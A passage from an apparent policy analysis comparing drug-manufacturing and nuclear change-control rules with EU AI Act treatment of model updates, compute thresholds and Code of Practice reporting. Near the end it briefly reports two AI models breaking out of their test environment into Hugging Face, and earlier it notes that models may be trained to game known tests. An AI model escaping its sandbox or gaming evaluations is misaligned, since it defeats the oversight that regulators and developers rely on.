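The vendor's incentives differ for changes made by customers. If the vendor's plan covers a customer's change, the change is not substantial, so the customer doesn't become the provider and the vendor stays responsible. A self-interested vendor would therefore write a plan that covers many of its own updates but few of its customers' changes.

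An authority could counter vagueness by accepting a planned change only if the plan includes a test that the new version could fail.

### A worked acceptance limit

For example, a provider might make a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency and retrain it every month. The plan requires the provider to test each new version on records of past patients that it kept out of the training data. Of these patients, 400 needed urgent care. The system's sensitivity is the share of such patients that it marks as urgent.

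The provider could simply require a score of at least 90% on the test, but a version with a true sensitivity of 88% might reach that by luck. The plan therefore uses a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of calculating which true rates are reasonably compatible with an observed one. It requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 0.90. With *n* positive cases, this is the same as requiring that

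observed sensitivity ≥ 0.90 + 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / *n*)

For 400 cases, the right-hand side is about 0.929. A version that detects 372 of the 400 patients passes because the lower end of its interval is about 0.901. A version that detects 368, or 92%, fails because its lower end is about 0.889.

This limit keeps out most bad versions, but many decent ones also fail. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.90 would pass only about 2% of the time, one at 0.93 a little more than half the time, and one at 0.95 about 97% of the time. The provider can reduce needless failures by collecting more cases. With 100 positive cases a version has to detect 96, but with 4,000 it has to detect only 3,638, or just under 91%.

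The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a version that marked every patient as urgent would have perfect sensitivity. It should cover repeated attempts as well. If the provider trained ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 0.90, and tested each on fresh cases, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one passed. Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that reports every training run, including discarded ones, and suggest that a regulator could set the required score and the tolerable failure rate.

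Overall sensitivity can also hide a failure in one group. Suppose that 40 of the 400 patients are over 80, and the new version detects 28 of them and 344 of the other 360. The total is 372, so the version passes, although it misses 30% of the patients over 80.

### Four levels of change in drug manufacturing

A plan only helps with changes the provider anticipated. For other changes, the AI Act mostly requires either a new assessment or none at all. US drug law used to have a similar problem with manufacturing changes. In 1985 the FDA adopted three ways of reporting them. It later explained that some changes have a significant potential to affect a drug's safety or effectiveness and others have less.

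The current US rule is 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application). It sorts changes into four levels by how likely they are to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

| Level | Potential for harm | When the company may distribute the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | A different method of sterilising the drug |
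| 30-day notice | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects | Finishing a protein drug on a larger scale with different equipment |
| Notice on distribution | Moderate, but of a kind the FDA has designated | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | Adding a stronger warning to the label |
| Annual report | Minimal | Immediately | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

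The company has to assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing the drug, even at the lowest level. The level determines whether the FDA sees the results beforehand. If a company chooses too low a level, the FDA can tell it during the 30 days that the change needs approval. If the FDA later rejects a change that is already in use, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug.

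Under the rule on labels, a company can strengthen a warning at once based on new evidence, but it generally needs approval to weaken one. The same approach would suit change D, the extra paragraph in a system prompt. A provider could add a safety instruction as soon as it notified the regulator, but would need permission to remove one. This would avoid delaying most safety fixes. However, it can be hard to tell whether an AI change increases or reduces safety. An instruction to refuse more medical questions might prevent some bad advice but also turn away people who need help.

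Even when review is graded by the size of the change, some changes make a product a new one. If a drug's approval relies partly on studies of another drug, the company can't use a supplement to the approved application to change the active ingredient or route of administration, because either change makes it a different drug.

The levels can also be combined with advance approval. According to the eCFR, a company may submit a protocol that sets out the tests and acceptance limits for a type of manufacturing change. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may move to a lower level. This seems better than an exemption, because the company must provide evidence to get faster treatment and the regulator is still told about the change.

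### Testing whether two biological medicines are alike

Many biological medicines are proteins made by living cells. The proteins are large and varied, and a small change in how a company grows the cells or purifies the proteins can alter them in ways that are hard to detect. This makes biological medicines a closer analogy to trained models than ordinary pills are. The guideline on changes to how they are manufactured is ICH Q5E, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. In Europe it appears as the European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

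The manufacturer compares the product made before and after the change. The two versions must be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about the product to be confident that any remaining differences won't make it less safe or effective. If laboratory tests establish this, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the clinical trials.

The comparison can end in several ways. The two products may look alike only because the laboratory methods can't detect the differences that matter, an outcome with no equivalent in a pass-or-fail test. The manufacturer should then consider further tests or a study in animals or patients. If the tests find a difference and the manufacturer can't rule out harm, it should also consider studies in animals or patients, because more laboratory data is unlikely to help.

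The tests a factory runs on every batch are generally not enough for this comparison. The factory chose them to confirm that an established process is still working, and a new process may go wrong in new ways. The guideline recommends measuring the same property by methods that rely on different physical or biological principles. It also recommends monitoring the product as it ages, since a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme may become apparent only as the product slowly breaks down. For an AI system, this might mean having both people and software grade the same answers, and testing long conversations as well as single questions.

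A result can be within its limits and still be a warning sign. If ten successive versions of the triage system each detected between 385 and 390 of the 400 patients and the next detected 373, the new version would pass, but the provider should find out why it detected fewer. European Medicines Agency guidance makes the same point about batches that meet the acceptance criteria but depart from past trends, and it advises manufacturers to look for drift over a series of changes.

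All this assumes that one company can test both products side by side. An AI provider would need to keep the old checkpoint usable. A customer that builds on someone else's model may be unable to compare the two versions if the provider has withdrawn the old one.

### Agreeing on which details matter

Most of the thousands of details that could change in a drug factory don't matter much. ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), also known as Q12, lets a company and its regulator agree in advance on which details are necessary to assure the product's quality. These "established conditions" are legally binding, and the company must make a submission to the regulator to change one. It manages other changes through its own quality system, which inspectors may check.

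A company that understands its process well can have fewer established conditions. If it has only a limited idea of how the inputs affect the product, it has to list many conditions, such as temperatures and raw material properties. With more knowledge, it can list only the most important ones. With very good knowledge and continuous measurement, it can commit mainly to results, which leaves it freer to adjust the inputs. But if it can't reasonably rule out that a process setting affects quality, that setting should be an established condition.

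Q12 also has its own version of the planned change, which works in two steps. The company first submits a protocol describing the change, the studies it will run, the limits the results must meet and the level of reporting it proposes. Once the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the studies. If the results meet the limits, the company reports them at the agreed level and makes the change. If they don't, it must use the ordinary procedure. The company must also check that its original risk assessment is still valid before making the change. A protocol that covers several changes should consider their combined effect.

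ICH does not allow a protocol to include any change that the company could evaluate only with new evidence about safety or effectiveness, such as data from a clinical study.

Drug companies wanted these tools partly because they sell the same product under many regulators. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, wrote in 2020 that getting even a simple change approved worldwide could take more than five years. Countries categorize changes differently, although ICH's annexes roughly match the categories, for example by pairing the US 30-day notice with the EU's "Type IB" variation. AI providers release new models far more often than every five years, so a graded system that each country applied separately could be nearly unworkable for them.

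### Nuclear operators that screen their own changes

US nuclear plants are constantly under repair, and their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lets operators make some changes without its approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, reproduced in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator compares each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it has to withstand. The operator can proceed without approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence and meets none of eight criteria. The table groups the criteria and gives a possible equivalent of each for an AI system.

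| The operator needs permission if the change would... | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in how often a known accident happens, or in how likely important equipment is to malfunction | The triage system misses urgent patients more often |
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either | The system starts sending patients home without a nurse's approval, so that a missed case does more harm |
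| Make a new type of accident possible, or a malfunction with a new result | A new tool lets the system delete patient records |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The provider relaxes the limit at which a filter blocks an answer |
| Depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis | The provider replaces the test cases or the way it scores them |

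AI rules could usefully borrow the criterion about methods. If a provider replaces its test at the same time as its model, a better score may mean only that the new test is easier. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC staff recognised this problem in 1997 and concluded that an operator using a new method must apply it to the plant both before and after the change. Operators may still adjust a method without permission if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

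The operator must write down why a change didn't need permission and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It must keep its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. If an AI provider screened its own updates without a similar duty, everyone else would have to trust the result.

"More than minimal" is open to interpretation. The NRC adopted the present criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier ones inconsistently. On 1 July 2026, as part of a wide set of reforms, the NRC (2026) proposed letting operators use numerical estimates for the criteria on frequency and likelihood. An operator could estimate how much a change would affect the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radioactive material, but would still have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection. Nobody has a comparable model of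 how a general-purpose AI system might cause an accident, so AI providers would have to rely more on judgement.

The same proposal would let the NRC approve an operator's process for validating its computer models, so the operator could change a model without a separate review. This resembles approving an AI developer's testing process once and then trusting its results. But the NRC rejects a single generic process and would require one tailored to each evaluation method. The proposal was not yet final on 28 October, when another rule became the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026).

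The rule also has a weakness for frequent updates. Under the eCFR text, the safety report includes changes the operator has already made under the rule, so the baseline for judging the next change moves. On a literal reading, many minimal increases could add up to a large one without ever requiring permission.

### Can the provider describe the change beforehand?

All these approaches depend on assumptions that may be false for language models. Approving a change in advance requires the provider to know what the change will do. That is doubtful for change C, a new reinforcement-learning stage that teaches the model agent skills. The provider can describe the training method but may not know what the model will be able to do afterwards, and it runs the training partly to find out. A plan that covered every possible result would allow the provider to release any model the training produced.

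The best reply is that a plan can specify results instead of changes. The triage provider doesn't have to predict how each month's data will alter the weights, because it has committed to detecting enough patients. ICH accepts this approach for some manufacturing steps and lets a company reuse one protocol for the same type of change. This would suit change A, retraining by the same recipe, and some cases of change E, such as storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16.

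But drug companies are allowed to commit mainly to results because they have shown that they understand the process. Developers of language models usually can't predict in much detail how a change to the training data will affect behaviour. For change C, the provider would also have to set limits for abilities the model doesn't have yet. The reply therefore works for narrow, repeated changes but not for training meant to produce something new.

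### Are the effects bounded?

Replacing a tablet-stamping machine with one of the same design won't alter the active ingredient. Fine-tuning is less predictable, because every weight it adjusts may contribute to every answer. A customer that trains a model to write letters in a law firm's style (change B) might also make it less cautious about something unrelated. If an established condition is anything whose influence nobody can reasonably rule out, almost every training decision would count as one. Nearly every update might then need prior approval, and grading changes by size would achieve little.

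The rules for biological medicines suggest a way to review AI changes whose effects are hard to predict. Makers of these medicines can't fully predict the effects of a process change either, so regulators required a broad comparison of the old and new products, but not new clinical trials every time. A drug company can't recall a pill that a patient has already swallowed, but an AI provider can limit the damage from behaviour it didn't predict. It can release the new version to 1% of users, withhold dangerous tools and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

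This is a fairly good reply for a model that runs on the provider's own servers. It is much weaker for a model whose weights people can download, since the provider can't take back the downloaded copies. Restoring the old version also helps only if somebody notices the problem.

The effects may also reach other companies' products. In Schnurr's hospital example, a planned update improved one system's risk scores but may have worsened the alarms of another system that used them. Under ICH's drug rules, a supplier that holds the confidential file on an ingredient is responsible for reporting relevant changes to the companies that rely on the file, so that they can assess the effects on their own products. An AI plan could include the same duty. The maker of the alarm system would still have to retest it, but would know that a retest was needed.

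### Do the acceptance tests cover what matters?

It is fairly clear what to test in the triage system, but a general-purpose assistant may write contracts, discuss an illness and run code, and nobody can list everything it should do well. A new version might pass hundreds of tests and still be worse at something none of them measured. A provider that knows the tests in advance may also train the model to pass them, deliberately or not, without improving it in general.

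A provider can get around part of this by comparing versions. It could give the old and new models the same large sample of real requests and have people examine the differences in their responses. It could then notice that the new model had started giving drug doses, even without a complete list of possible failures. It could also keep some test cases from the staff who train the model, and replace those cases regularly.

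Such a comparison would catch many common changes but few rare ones. Suppose the new model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 requests. A comparison of 10,000 requests would miss it about 90% of the time, yet a service that handled ten million requests a day would produce about 100 cases daily. To find failures like this, the provider needs people who try to provoke them, and it is hard to reduce their work to a fixed passing score in a plan.

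Drug regulators exclude changes that need new clinical evidence, and this seems the best rule to borrow here. For AI, this would mean excluding any change that the provider could only evaluate with new expert testing or a study with real users. The regulator would only have to judge what evidence would be convincing, not predict what the change would do. Monthly retraining of the triage system could stay in a plan if the tests included enough elderly patients, and so could a compressed copy of the system after a side-by-side comparison. The agent training in change C could not, because the old tests would provide little evidence about the new abilities.

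## A provider's own updates to a general-purpose model

A substantial unplanned change to a high-risk system produces a new system that needs a new assessment. By contrast, the European Commission regards a general-purpose model as the same model however much its provider retrains, compresses or extends it, if the result descends from the same original training run. An update therefore never requires the provider to start again with a first review, but the provider's duties continue for as long as the model exists.

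### The lifecycle rule

The first major stage in building a large language model is pre-training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of text and other data. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come later. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Whatever the provider develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models".

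The Commission's reason is that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell one model from another. A provider might distil a large model into a small one, quantise the small one to run on phones, and merge two fine-tuned versions of the large one. To count the models in this family, a regulator would have to decide which versions are separate models, and any rule for doing so would be fairly arbitrary.

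The same techniques still produce some borderline cases. If a provider trains a small model from scratch on a great deal of data to imitate a large one, the small model has arguably had a large pre-training run of its own. It could then be either a new model or a stage in the old one's lifecycle. A model merged from two different runs would seem to belong to two lifecycles. Such mergers are rare, because averaging unrelated weights seldom produces anything useful, but small distilled models are ordinary commercial products.

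The lifecycle rule is in paragraph 23 of the English text dated 18 July 2025, and its consequences are in paragraph 24. The numbering can differ by one between copies because a stray paragraph number on an example about music generators raises all the later numbers. Formally, the Commission approved the content of a draft that day. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), now offers the guidelines in all 24 official languages and mentions no change to the lifecycle rule. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

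### The threshold in the April 2025 draft

Three months earlier, the Commission had leaned toward the opposite position. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* separated "distinct models" from versions of a model. A provider's own modification could produce a distinct model if it used enough compute.

The draft had two thresholds. For the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as documentation, a modification created a distinct model if it used more than roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of compute. This was a third of 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft counted a model as general-purpose. For the extra duties on the most capable models, the modification had to change the model's risks significantly, and the AI Office would presume that it did if it used more than roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

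The provider of the 70-billion-weight model described earlier would have crossed the lower threshold with about 8 billion tokens of further training and the higher one with about 8 trillion. The law firm's fine-tune in change B used about a thousandth of the lower amount. A provider could therefore have needed new documentation quite often, but its updates would rarely have triggered the presumption that the model's risks had changed.

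The draft had some support in Recital 97 of the Act, which states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models" and doesn't distinguish between changes by the provider and changes by others. The final guidelines, however, drop the threshold for the provider's own changes and keep one for everyone else. The AI Office had warned in the draft that its focus on the pre-training run was "especially likely to change", so a future revision could bring a threshold back.

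### Where compute still counts

The Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. All of a provider's later training counts towards that total because it belongs to the same model.

The 70-billion-weight model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the limit. If the provider later added a reinforcement-learning stage that used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit or of learning that it would. It couldn't restart the count by giving the new version another name. Providers that start below the limit must track their compute throughout the model's life.

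A provider whose model is above the limit may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. This duty to notify again is probably the closest thing to a substantial-modification trigger in the rules for general-purpose models. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the procedure for contesting a classification among the additions to the April draft.

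### Continuous duties

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the provider's continuing duties are mostly paperwork. The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date, apply a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties don't require the provider to test an updated model for safety.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk continuously. According to the European Commission, they may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines leave the details to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the duties on systemic risk in its Safety and Security chapter.

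Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the Code by August 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign, as PPC Land reported. Refusing doesn't exempt a company from the Act. In the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the list of documents to submit includes a report from each non-signatory on how it intends to comply.

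### When the provider must update its Model Report

Before a model with systemic risk goes on the market, a signatory has to complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

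- A condition that the provider itself listed in the report as one that would invalidate its reasoning has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it has access to have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
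- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because testing methods have improved.

Several of these can happen without any change to the weights, and the last two can happen without the provider changing anything. The list is therefore broader than the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, which requires a change to the system.

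Each update involves a full risk assessment, although the provider need not repeat parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate. The deadlines vary.

| Event | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to release a deliberate change that calls for an update | Complete the assessment and update the report | Before the change reaches the market |
| It learns of other grounds, such as an incident | The same | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
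| Time passes, and the model is still among its most capable on the market | Send the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| It has approved an updated report internally | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |
| It needs longer to submit the report | Send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding | Up to 15 extra business days, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |

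The AI Office doesn't approve any of these updates. The provider has to finish the report before it releases the change, but then has five business days to submit the report, so users may have the new version before the AI Office has read about it.

The provider can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed in capabilities, tendencies or access since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for every risk that the provider identified. The first exception requires no change at all, whereas the ordinary trigger for a new report is a material change, so small changes that don't individually require a new report will still be covered in the six-monthly one.

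But the six-month rule covers only the provider's most capable models. An older, cheaper model can drop out of the rule as soon as the provider releases a better one, even if the older model has far more users. After that, only the ordinary trigger applies.

The Model Report also has to describe how the provider expects to develop the model over the next six months. This description resembles the change plans that drug regulators approve, except that describing a change in advance doesn't excuse the provider from assessing it later. Providers therefore have no incentive to write broad plans.

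### Lighter tests between full assessments

A provider that tested a model only before release could train it for months without noticing a dangerous new ability. The Code therefore requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at set trigger points. The provider can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computing power used to run the model, or the tools available to it. For example, it might run automated tests after every reinforcement-learning stage, every three months, and whenever it connects the model to a new tool. If the results are worrying, the provider must widen the investigation or carry out a full assessment.

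The provider chooses the trigger points and justifies them in its safety policy, which it shows to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues set no minimum number of trigger points and no maximum interval between them. They exempt the lighter tests from the Code's standards for full evaluations, which cover scientific rigour, the testing team's skill and the effort put into drawing out what the model can do. This makes frequent testing practical, but a reassuring result is weaker evidence. If testers make little effort to draw out an ability, they may miss it, and the provider would then have no reason to carry out the full assessment.

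### Relying on an earlier model

The Code reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed. The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". Either it has been through the full process and the AI Office has received its report, or it was on the market before the Code was published. The provider must also know enough about the earlier model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

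The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
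3. The provider knows of no difference between the two, for instance in their safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the new model riskier.

Suppose the reference model scores 62, 48 and 71 on three biology tests, and the new model scores 50, 58 and 60. The new model's average is lower, but it would probably fail the second condition because it gained ten points on one test. With scores of 60, 49 and 70, it would probably pass, since a one-point gain is within most margins of error.

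A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent external evaluators for that risk. The Code otherwise requires this testing unless the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

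This comparison covers one version at a time, even though all versions count as one model under the lifecycle rule. The exception is sensible because the released version's good record shouldn't count for a "helpful-only" version.

The conditions suit the compressed copy in change E. Compression rarely makes a model more capable, so the copy will usually pass the benchmarks. It might still refuse fewer dangerous requests than the original. The third condition would cover this only if the provider knew or had reason to suspect it, and a provider that tested only the copy's abilities might not.

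### A new reinforcement-learning stage

Under the lifecycle rule, a model still counts as the same model after change C, which adds agent skills through reinforcement learning. If the model doesn't have systemic risk, the provider updates its documentation and can release the new version without a safety assessment under these rules.

If the model does have systemic risk and the provider has signed the Code, the requirements are much stricter, and the lack of a new-model trigger makes little practical difference for this change. The Code lists further training that materially changes a model's capabilities as an example of grounds for an update, so the provider must complete a full assessment before release. It probably can't rely on an earlier model, because agent skills create new ways to cause harm, so it must also look for external evaluators. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business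 days for most evaluations.

Smaller versions of change C are harder to judge. A provider might add agent skills in ten short stages, each of which slightly improves the model's performance. It could judge every stage immaterial, and the Code doesn't define "material". As with small monthly changes to a high-risk system, the total change would show only if the provider compared the model with the version last assessed. The Code's wording favours that comparison, because the test is whether the reported justification still holds. For one of the provider's most capable models, the six-monthly report would also catch the accumulated change, though by then users might have had the new abilities for months.

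A provider must finish the assessment before it puts a new version on the market. If it uses the version only inside the company, it has a reasonable amount of time to finish. However, an agent may be most dangerous before release, when its safeguards are incomplete.

### Two products from one run

The lifecycle rule also applies when the names differ. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights, are clearly two versions of one model. A less obvious case would be a provider that sells a general assistant and, a year later, a coding agent with a different name, built from the same pre-training run through a long period of reinforcement learning. The Commission would treat both products as one model, even though their prices and abilities differ.

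This has some good effects. The provider has to describe both products in the Model Report, including how their risks and safeguards differ. If the coding agent causes a serious incident, the provider also has grounds to reconsider the assistant, even if the assistant has a clean record, and can't treat the two records as separate because both products use the same model.

The second product's launch is less closely controlled. Under the Act, a model goes on the market when it first becomes available, which happened when the provider released the assistant. The coding agent therefore counts as an update, and the provider must carry out a full assessment only if it has grounds to think that the old justification no longer holds. Substantial new abilities would almost certainly give it such grounds. But if the provider only adjusted the assistant's style and sold it under a new name, it could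 reasonably decide against a new assessment, which seems right. If it had instead built a nearly identical product from a second pre-training run, that product would be a new model and would need an assessment before release.

The rule may also cause a problem during the Act's transitional period. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the assistant went on sale in June 2025 and the coding agent is legally the same model, the provider could argue that the 2027 deadline covers both. This follows from a literal reading of the two rules together, though it is very unlikely to be the intention. The problem will disappear in 2027, and it matters less for providers that replace their pre-trained models often.

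### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

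If the AI Office disputed a provider's decision not to revise its Model Report after an update, it could ask for the provider's reasons, test the new version itself and order changes if it disagreed with the answer. The Code makes this easier by requiring signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and produce them on request. But the AI Office can use these powers only after the provider has acted, and the provider doesn't have to wait for permission.

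So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty providers received them. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

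The AI Office has few technical staff for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each provider that received a request, and a single provider may release several versions in a few months. The office therefore depends heavily on what companies report. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

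### Is it a good rule?

The best argument for the lifecycle rule is that a provider can't escape it through its choice of what to call an update. If duties depended on whether something was a new model, a company would have a reason to call a major upgrade version 4.1. A compute threshold would be harder to manipulate, but a provider could still keep each round of training just below it. Neither tactic helps under the lifecycle rule, because the duties don't start again with each new model.

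The rule also covers unreleased versions of a model that is already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market, and a provider might argue that this exempts an unreleased checkpoint. That argument is much weaker if earlier versions from the same training run are already on the market, because the checkpoint is then legally the same model. The rule does not weaken the argument for an unreleased model from an entirely new run.

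Unlike later updates, however, a first release sets a fixed date by which an assessment must exist. A provider that releases a new model without a report is plainly in breach. If it releases an update without revising the report, the AI Office first has to show that the provider had reasonable grounds to think the change was material. The provider judges whether a change is material, and it has the most information but also the most to gain from a quick release.

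Using pre-training as the dividing line is also becoming harder to defend. It made sense when pre-training supplied nearly all of a model's abilities and later stages mostly adjusted how it responded. Reinforcement learning can now add important skills, so two versions built from the same pre-training run may differ more in ability than two models from separate runs.

A threshold like the one in the April draft wouldn't solve this, since a training stage can add a dangerous skill while using little compute. A better remedy would be to make the provider's judgements visible. The Code doesn't require providers to supply a list, comparable to the summaries that US nuclear operators send their regulator, of the updates they considered immaterial. The AI Office can request the records behind such a decision, but it first has to know about the update.

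## The one-third compute threshold for modifying someone else's model

When a provider updates its own general-purpose model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the update took. But if someone else (a "downstream modifier") changes the model using more than a third of its original training compute, they normally become the provider of the modified model and take on legal duties of their own.

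### The rule

Under the AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model may create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

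It is unclear how far the word "indicative" allows exceptions to the one-third threshold. The guidelines' definition of a general-purpose model also uses a compute threshold and allows exceptions in both directions, but the guidelines include no similar statement about modifiers. The European Commission is more definite in its FAQ, where modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, instead treats significant change as the overarching rule, so a modification below the threshold could still make the modifier a provider. The guidelines support this reading, but a company that stayed below a third could reasonably cite the FAQ in its defence.

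The rule applies only to a modifier that is separate from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. This is hard to judge when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, which lets the customer send training data to the provider's servers without receiving the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment and suggest in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has since published answers to companies' questions, in which duties depend on the degree of modification and on operational control.

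If whoever controls the weights counts as the modifier, the original provider is usually the modifier when a customer fine-tunes the model through its API. The customer's version then falls under the lifecycle rule and doesn't become a new model, however much compute the fine-tuning uses. A provider with 10,000 such customers would have to keep 10,000 variants within its own risk assessment, even though the customers chose the data. A customer that downloads the weights and trains them on its own machines is clearly the modifier.

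### What counts as training compute

The guidelines' annex on estimating compute defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means the operations that contribute directly to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it means nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Does it count for a model with systemic risk? |
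|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discarded | Yes |
| Training the existing weights that a model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
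| Training the larger model that a distilled model imitates | No |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning | No |

The choice of definition can determine whether a modifier crosses the threshold when it uses reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate large numbers of answers to learn from. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on one takes about 6. Suppose a modifier has the 70-billion-weight model generate 10 trillion tokens and trains it on 3 trillion of them. The training takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20% of the original compute. The generation takes another 1.4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 42%. The narrower definition applies here because the model doesn't have systemic risk, and it seems to leave out the generation, so the modifier stays below a third. For a model with systemic risk, the generation would count,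 and the same proportions would put the modifier above a third.

It is also unclear how the threshold applies to merged models. A merged model's total includes the compute behind all the weights that went into it, but the annex doesn't say whether this also counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, someone who averages two equally large models on a laptop has used 100% of the original compute; otherwise, they have used almost none.

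The Commission accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous for a threshold that depends on dividing one estimate by another. If both estimates are off by the full 30% in opposite directions, a reported share of 25% could mean a true share of anywhere from about 13% to 46%.

### The arithmetic

For most language models, the annex allows the rule of thumb given earlier, 6 × weights × tokens. The 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the one-third threshold for modifying it is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on each new token takes 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹¹, FLOP. A modifier therefore reaches the threshold after 5 trillion tokens.

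That is a third of the original 15 trillion, and this is no coincidence. The modifier trains the same number of weights as the original provider did, so the weights cancel out:

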